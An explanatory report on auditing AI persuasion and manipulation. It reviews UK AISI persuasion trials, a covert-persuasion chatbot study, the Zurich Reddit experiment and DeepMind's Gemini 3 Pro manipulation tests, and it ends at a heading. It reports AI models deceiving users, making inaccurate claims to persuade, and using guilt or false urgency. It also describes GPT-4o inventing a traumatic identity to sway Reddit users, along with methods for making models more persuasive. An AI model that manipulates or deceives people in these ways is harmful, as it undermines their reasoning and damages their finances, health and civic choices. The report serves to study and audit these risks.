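# Auditing persuasive AI systems against societal values over time

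## Audits, persuasion and manipulation: the terms explained

Chatbots and recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed) influence what people believe and do. An audit of such a system is a structured check of that influence against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. The standard may be a law, a company's own policy, or values gathered from the public. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the methods to financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences, and dates the academic literature on auditing algorithms from a 2014 article.

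Suppose a woman of 58 asks a chatbot whether to move her workplace pension from a steady fund to a riskier one. The chatbot could compare the charges, the past returns and the years she has left until retirement, then recommend staying put. It could tell her that people who love their children don't leave money in a slow fund. It could say that the steady fund lost money last year, when it actually gained. The screen could show the riskier fund preselected. Or the provider could withhold her account balance until she agrees to switch.

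### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the broad term for all of these attempts to influence her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. The comparison of charges and returns is rational persuasion, because it offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up when she examines them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The remark about her children is manipulation because it uses guilt to make one fund feel wrong without telling her anything about either fund.

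The false statement about last year's loss is deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. Withholding the balance is coercion, which restricts a person's options without interfering with her reasoning. The ticked box is a nudge, a change to the setting in which someone chooses, made to influence the choice.

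Persuasion is not wrong in itself. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, call rational persuasion almost always acceptable. Politics and commerce both depend on people trying to change each other's minds. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early survey of AI persuasion, cites more than $14 billion of political advertising in the run-up to the 2020 US election. A pension chatbot that used correct figures to talk thousands of people out of a bad transfer would be very persuasive and would be doing its job. Before counting a system's persuasiveness against it, an auditor therefore has to know how it changed people's minds and whether those people ended up worse off.

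The border between manipulation and everything else is harder to draw than the pension case suggests. Philosophers have no agreed definition. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, which suits feeds rather well, since few users can tell why one video followed another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises an awkward set of counterexamples: nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard *not* to notice, and people call them manipulative all the same. (Susser and colleagues suspect that these are mostly failed attempts at concealment.)

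Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which means getting someone to adopt a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. That definition covers guilt trips but does not easily cover nagging. Defining manipulation as pressure short of coercion would include nagging but miss a quiet lie, which exerts no pressure. Counting every appeal to feeling as manipulation would be too broad. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body appeals to the emotions, but few people would call it manipulative.

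An auditor can probably work without a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion by the philosopher Anne Barnhill that agreeing on the word matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and then asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Akbulut and colleagues take a similar approach, looking for eight named cues in a model's replies, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Two auditors using the same list can compare their findings, which they could not do if they were arguing about the nature of autonomy. But they will miss any manipulative cues that aren't on the list.

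Nudges need separate treatment because nobody can avoid them entirely. A chatbot that describes two funds has to describe one of them first, and defenders of nudging infer that choosing the order deliberately is therefore harmless. The encyclopedia replies that passengers on a packed train inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. By that test, a clearly labelled default that enrols people in a savings plan looks acceptable, while a pre-ticked box for whichever fund pays the provider the most commission looks unacceptable.

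Many definitions of manipulation are also hard to apply to software because they assume a manipulator who intends to influence the target. A recommender system that tests many layouts and keeps the one that holds attention longest may end up with a layout that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it on purpose. Some philosophers respond by dropping the requirement of intent, while others blame the designer for taking too little care. *Artificial Influence* does not require intent in its definition of AI persuasion. That seems practical for an audit, because auditors can count techniques, measure effects and examine how much care the company took, but they have no good way to inspect a motive inside a model.

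Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which lies in the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. A chatbot that used guilt to try to persuade a thousand pension customers, and persuaded none of them, would do only process harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques where they cause significant harm or are likely to, so it might well not cover these failed attempts, but a company policy against the technique itself would.

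These distinctions are easier to define than to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates manipulation from rational persuasion in much the same way, but treats how to identify harmful manipulation as an unsettled question. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act on a user's behalf, concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

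### The parts and kinds of audit

The word "audit" is ambiguous. In finance, the modern practice goes back to a British statute of 1844 that required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Social scientists use the word for a kind of field experiment. In the best-known example, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Mökander notes that professional auditors aim to reassure, whereas academics have often used audit studies to expose injustice. AI auditing draws on both traditions, so a reader told only that somebody "audited" a system needs to ask which kind of audit was meant.

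In this report, an audit has four parts: a standard, evidence, a conclusion and a required response. Suppose the pension provider's policy forbids its chatbot to use guilt or false urgency. That rule is the standard. The evidence might be a sample of real conversations, some test conversations and an experiment with volunteers. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement of whether the chatbot meets the rule, along with how confident the auditor is. The required response is what the auditee (the company whose system or practices the auditor examines) must do next, such as rewriting the chatbot's instructions and submitting to another check by a fixed date.

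The required response is the easiest part of an audit to leave out. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which auditors may recommend action, but the company remains responsible for taking it. The company can ignore the recommendation unless a regulator, a contract or public pressure backs it.

A capability evaluation measures only what a system can do. An evaluator might find that a model can shift people's views on pension funds by eight points on a hundred-point scale, without anyone having decided how many points would be too many. The number becomes audit evidence once someone compares it with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any such measurement and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it describes combine the two, with access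 to information that the company does not publish.

A company's own risk assessment differs mainly in who carries it out. Staff list what might go wrong and judge whether the safeguards are adequate, while their employer is waiting to release the product. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework". Formal internal audits have a similar problem. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find them credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

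Insiders see more, though. An outside auditor may have access only to the public version of the product, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of any deeper audit. Independence means the auditor's freedom from the audited company's money, control and power over publication. It is hard to combine with good access because the company grants that access.

Audits also differ in what they examine. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed three layers of audit. A governance audit examines the organisation's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality controls. A model audit tests the underlying language model before anyone builds it into a product. An application audit examines the finished product and continues while people use it.

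The pension chatbot shows why they wanted all three. The underlying model might show no problems in tests, but the provider might then add an instruction to mention the riskier fund wherever possible, because that fund earns the provider more. Only an audit of the application would find the result. A governance audit would examine why nobody at the provider objected. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says that advertisers, platform operators and tool suppliers can shape what a system does through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives, and it treats this as a separate problem from hacking and deliberate misuse.

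### Where the standard comes from

Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with predefined rules, from risk audits, which are more open-ended and look for what could go wrong. The open-ended approach helps auditors find harms that no rule covers. But auditors need a standard to conclude that a system has failed, and standards for "societal values" usually come from three sources.

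Law has the most force, but it is often vague where an auditor needs precision. Article 5, for example, leaves a lot of room for argument about which harms are significant. Company policy can be far more specific, down to the phrases a chatbot must avoid, but the company being audited wrote it and can change it. Public consultation avoids leaving the choice to legislators or companies alone, though its results depend on whom the organisers ask and how they word the question, and participants will still disagree with one another.

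This disagreement is unlikely to go away. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, and they regard the choice between them as political. They expect only that an audit can bring such choices into the open, where people can contest them. An auditor can establish that a chatbot kept to a rule about guilt and urgency, but a clean report does not settle whether the rule was right.

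### Who does the work

No single profession can do all of this. Behavioural scientists run the trials that test whether people changed their minds. Engineers obtain the conversation logs and access to the model, which can be difficult. Verma and colleagues list missing logs and poor documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Lawyers work out what a duty requires, for instance whether losing a few thousand pounds of retirement income would count as significant harm.

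Judging harm also requires people who know who is likely to be hurt. A clinician can recognise that pressure most customers would ignore might be dangerous for someone with early dementia or a gambling disorder. An ethicist can ask whether nudging people to save respects them, even when it is well meant. Customers report behaviour that specialists would not think to test for, such as an assistant that brings up the transfer in every conversation, or one that pushes harder after any mention of debt. Brundage and colleagues expect that a single auditing firm will sometimes lack the necessary range of expertise, and suggest subcontracting or consortia.

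### Measuring an effect

The behavioural scientists' main tool is the randomised controlled trial, which What Works' *Will this policy work* (2020), a British government guide, describes as usually the most accurate way of finding out whether an intervention works. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign half of 2,000 volunteers to discuss pensions with the chatbot and the other half, the control group, to discuss cooking with it. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with the statement "I should move my pension into the riskier fund" on a scale from 0 to 100. If the pension group averages 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (units on that scale). A stock market rally during the trial would raise both averages by about the same amount, so it would barely change the difference. The control group lets researchers compare the result with what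 would have happened, as David Torgerson of the University of York puts it, "if you had changed nothing".

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British political opinions, measures persuasion in this way. Conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points further than a fixed written message from the same model did. The study also describes the conversations as 41% more persuasive. Both figures describe the same gap correctly, but the percentage sounds much more alarming, so readers need to distinguish percentages from percentage points.

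An average effect of eight points could mean that everybody shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a long way, and for a pension provider the second would be much worse. The size of the effect also depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read one-sided information cards, so their results show what the chatbot added to the cards. A comparison with people who had read nothing could well have produced different numbers. The size of an effect also does not show how the system achieved it, so researchers measure efficacy (how much people change, compared with a control group) separately from propensity (how often the system uses manipulative techniques).

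Any such result can also go out of date as developers adjust the model, providers rewrite its instructions, and users find new things to ask. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true. An audit of the pension chatbot would then expire as soon as the provider switched to a new model, however recent the report. The next auditor would have to use tests that allowed a fair comparison with the previous audit.

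## The UK AI Security Institute's persuasion trials

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for risks to the public. To measure persuasion, its researchers instruct a model to argue for a political position, pay members of the public to talk to it, and compare their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's summary for general readers, acknowledges that there is little evidence so far of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. AISI's researchers want to know which techniques work before that changes.

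The largest of the trials, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Researchers from the Institute and several universities ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 positions on British political issues. The paper first reported 76,977 participants. *Science* has since corrected this to 76,977 responses from 42,357 people.

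Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. When the researchers followed up a month later with some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its immediate effect remained.

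### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models and messages tailored to the individual, which had prompted much of the earlier worry about AI persuasion, were not the main causes of persuasion in the trials. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one, even when the researchers trained models on people's opinions, ages and party loyalties.

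Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, made more difference. Companies reveal little about how they do it. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is a larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Both versions also had the same name, which is a problem for auditors.

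The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move its reader. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the average effect of two open models from Meta, which was 7.3 points without it. The smaller of the two, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

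So an auditor who tested only the best-known products could miss a small, free model that somebody had tuned for persuasion at home.

The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. The researchers tested eight prompts, and the most effective told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a prompt that simply asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple prompt. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

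Prompting a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on newer models in two large survey experiments on American issues. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models considerably less so. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 17 percentage points with a plain prompt, but by only 13 with the information prompt. An evaluator who uses the same "best" prompt on every company's model will therefore underestimate how persuasive some of them are.

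### More persuasive, less accurate

If a model persuades people by making many factual claims, it matters a lot whether those claims are accurate. In the *Science* study, a language model with web search graded 466,769 claims from the conversations. Professional fact-checkers graded a sample, and their scores agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match).

Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the information prompt, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model made Meta's models more persuasive but slightly less accurate.

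The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation. Such a system would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims were not necessarily what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. AISI's plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to keep producing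 facts eventually runs out of good ones and uses worse ones.

When the researchers trained Meta's models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. So it seems possible for a company to improve one without giving up the other, and an auditor can reasonably ask for measurements of both.

### AI against expert persuaders

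A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how much a person could change opinions under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots produced a larger shift than a campaign video on immigration, 20 percentage points compared with 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot conversation contained more than 600 words of argument. A fairer comparison would have a person argue through the same chat interface.

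Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that contest at the Institute and reported it in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, released in June 2026 and revised in November. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age, with either an AI or a human, without being told which.

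The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic. Researchers call this an active control, and it should cancel out any change that comes merely from having a conversation.

The researchers recruited increasingly strong human opponents. They began with members of an online survey panel, then held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and recruited elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

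| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 4.6 points when the researchers pool three experiments, but 6.0 points in the experiment where those debaters competed. The 6.0 is the right figure to compare with the 4.1 for coached debaters, which also comes from a single experiment.

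For the coaching, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool the researchers had built around the AI. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. No individual in the first two experiments convincingly beat the AI's average, and the best of them, a coached debater, scored 4 points below it.

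In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then added a condition that held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

Language models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the sample already collected, the next target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, if the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest becomes 45, which would bring the final average back to 51.

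Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but they found it more human.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say, rather than from a special understanding of the listener. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects. The humans were also at a disadvantage because the chat window did not let them paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers might close some of the gap if they had a good file of ready-made answers or could speak to people face to face. Still, commercial chatbots don't have to wait 92 seconds before replying, so the result without the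 limits is more relevant for judging an actual product.

### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each person give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Eighteen canvassers from the canvassing firm, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.4 pence per person and the AI by 17.2 pence.

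Hackenburg and colleagues correctly describe this as nearly three times as effective, but the difference was 11 pence, out of money the researchers had provided. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that success with fractions of a pound may not carry over to real decisions about giving. That objection seems fair, since people who part easily with a small windfall may be much harder to persuade when a canvasser or chatbot asks for a monthly payment from their own bank account.

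The Institute has also produced better evidence on political action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

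The models and prompts that changed opinions most differed from those that collected the most signatures. Telling the model to use facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, though with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could have missed a moderate one. The opinion changes came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An audit that measured only opinions would overlook a chatbot that was very good at getting sympathisers to act.

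### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Participants in all these trials were, in effect, paid for their attention. Someone at home can close the chat window, and most people never start a conversation about the state pension age. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that 14 minutes of sustained argument would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. When they contacted participants again in September 2026, about four to ten months after the conversations, much of the change in opinion had disappeared, whether the persuader was a human or an AI. They could no longer detect any effect on donations.

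Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. The cost figures Simon cites are consistent with this. By one estimate, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative.

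People may also avoid AI campaigners when they can. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which people viewed political outreach less favourably if it involved AI. But participants were judging outreach they expected rather than any they had experienced. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

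Linch places current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional persuader. This is lower than the laboratory results alone would suggest, mainly because so little effect is visible in the world. I would be cautious about that reason, because a shift of a point or two across a whole electorate would be very hard to see without a control group.

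*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides a comparison for the Institute's trials. The researchers built their own chatbot service, recruited 3,160 American voters, and let them use it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to add a sentence or two about universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject. It argued against whatever the participant already thought. Another group used the normal assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same topic, much like those in the Institute's trials.

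Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated effect was 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the stealth persuasion, which could be due to chance.

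Part of the explanation is that the argument rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never saw it. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is much less persuasive than several minutes of debate.

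Timing probably exaggerates the gap as well. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many people in the stealth group had last read about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. (This comparison is shakier than the main one, since it depends on what people happened to talk about.)

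Pushing harder would have put users off. Even with such restrained instructions, the stealth group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. People noticed at once in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

The laboratory results may understate how persuasive AI models can be. Linch reports that people who run these experiments find it difficult to draw out a model's full ability, for practical and ethical reasons. A fraudster can lie about who is writing, pick out lonely or frightened people, and keep going for months, none of which a university ethics committee would approve. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the related point that human experiments face ethical obstacles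 on the most harmful subjects.

This also applies to the field experiment. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made some of them wary. They also changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Their result is good evidence about a company that quietly edits the instructions of a general-purpose assistant, but much weaker evidence about a romance scam.

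### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025 researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without their consent. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. GPT-4o wrote replies through anonymous accounts, and readers did not know that they were arguing with an AI or taking part in an experiment. According to Linch, the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In different replies, the AI pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The news site The Decoder reported that the researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

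Linch calls the study unethical but also thinks this makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people for harmful ends will not ask permission either. Linch compares the result with an OpenAI test in which paid contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the same forum.

The two tests differed in too many ways for the jump from 78 to 98 to show how much ethical research misses. The contractors judged the quality of an argument, while the forum's users decided whether they had changed their own minds. The Zurich accounts could also draw on invented life stories. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked to hear the other side, so they are hardly typical of the public.

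The experiment does show that a widely available model would invent a traumatic past to win an argument with a stranger, which is worth knowing. But researchers could have found this out by asking the model for draft replies and never posting them. Instead, people who may have experienced rape or racism ended up confiding in, or arguing with, an invented person, without being given the chance to refuse. Velez and colleagues also didn't tell their participants what the chatbot was trying to do, but those participants had agreed to be in a study and knew that persuasion was possible. Getting that consent seems worth some loss of realism.

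### A capability without a standard

The Institute's trials are strong evidence of what models can do when someone tells them to persuade. The researchers registered their plans in advance, used large samples, published their analysis code and list no AI company among their funders. But outsiders cannot read most of the conversations from the expert trials. The Institute withholds them because they often contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. It has released 24 examples, along with the data behind the reported results.

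But the trials are capability evaluations rather than audits, since a model that beats a world champion debater by a few points hasn't broken any rule. They also don't show how a product behaves when nobody has asked it to persuade. The pension provider's chatbot would have its own instructions and filters, and customers who mostly want to know their balance. To find out whether it breaks the provider's rule against guilt and false urgency, an auditor would have to test that chatbot itself, and count the manipulative techniques it uses as well as the people whose minds it changes.

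Velez and colleagues also suggest that outside auditors repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and watch for a new political slant, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in its replies. They suggest that evaluators measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, too. For a commercial chatbot, that would normally require the company's conversation logs.

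## Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tested Gemini 3 Pro in both of these ways, counting the manipulative techniques the model used and measuring how many people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the United States, Britain and India). They published the results in March 2026, four months after Google judged the model acceptable to release. All twelve authors work for Google DeepMind, so the company was assessing its own product.

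### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited participants through online work platforms and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the "explicit steering" condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants in both conditions exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The control group flipped through information cards that favoured one side.

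The finance task is much like the pension example. Participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform. They split an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a riskier one, then heard the case for one of them. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had more worrying side effects. The policy task used national issues, such as high-speed rail in Britain, work requirements for Medicaid in the United States and farm subsidies in India.

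Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. Akbulut and colleagues counted two outcomes. A belief "flipped" if someone crossed from the other side of 50 to the side the model or cards favoured. It "strengthened" if someone who already leaned that way, or had no preference, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A person who started at 60 would have to reach 80, and anything less doesn't count. The UK AI Security Institute reports the average movement instead, so these results aren't directly comparable with its 9.4 points.

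Participants then received two requests to act. The first, which cost nothing, was to sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second involved their bonus pay. In Britain, people could donate up to £3 to a campaign group or stake £1 on their investment plan, and those in the health task could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The researchers had made up the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements, and explained this in a debriefing with a compulsory quiz.

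### How many people changed their minds

The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, followed by odds ratios comparing each AI condition with the cards. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
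| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
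| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Odds ratios are easy to misread. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched to the fund that the explicitly steered model favoured and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. Among people who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.44. The shares who switched were 65% and 35%, so people in the first group were slightly less than twice as likely to switch, not 3.44 times as likely. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and if the interval includes 1, chance could explain the result.

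The AI's lead over the cards was largest in finance, smaller in public policy and smallest in health. In health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants there found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because its built-in safeguards on medical subjects made it stick closely to its instructions.

However, much of this ranking comes from differences in how well the cards worked. Among people who already leaned the model's way, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health, which is the reverse order. Finance stands out because the cards strengthened the beliefs of so few people there (17%, against 58% in health). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards worked unusually well, perhaps because they were written as focus group reviews. *Protecting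 people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google's summary for general readers, reports that the AI was least effective on health but leaves out this qualification.

Participants' actions changed less than their opinions. Explicit steering raised the share who staked their bonus from 52% to 62%, and the share who signed a petition from 34% to 40%. Donations and supplement trials also increased, but by so little that the increases could be due to chance.

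The experiments also cannot show how much of the change came from manipulation. The efficacy measure counts anyone who changed their mind, whether because of guilt or a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. They suggest that in finance the conversation may simply have helped people engage with the technical details. Changing one's mind wasn't necessarily harmful either, because some participants heard the case for the steady fund and the design made neither fund the wrong choice.

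*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a much smaller trial of 233 participants that handles both problems better. Its comparison group talked to a neutral AI agent instead of reading cards, and participants' options included a best choice and harmful ones. People who talked to the manipulative agents were significantly more likely to move towards the harmful options. The trial covered financial decisions, where users may put too much trust in an AI's apparent objectivity, and emotional ones, where an AI could exploit low self-esteem or peer pressure. But every decision was hypothetical. A stronger test would combine this trial's neutral agent and clearly harmful options with the DeepMind study's sample size and small amounts of real money.

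### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions the researchers offered, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. British and American participants were more alike, although the Americans were more likely to donate after the policy task and to become firmer in their views.

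Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. That seems a sensible precaution, but the 22 out of 24 is weaker evidence for it than it appears. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show how much the AI added in each country. They show that the three populations responded differently to the whole exercise, and perhaps that Indians are more willing to sign petitions in general. The policy questions also differed, so a gap between Britain and India could arise because one group discussed school fees and the other discussed fertiliser subsidies.

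### Counting manipulative cues

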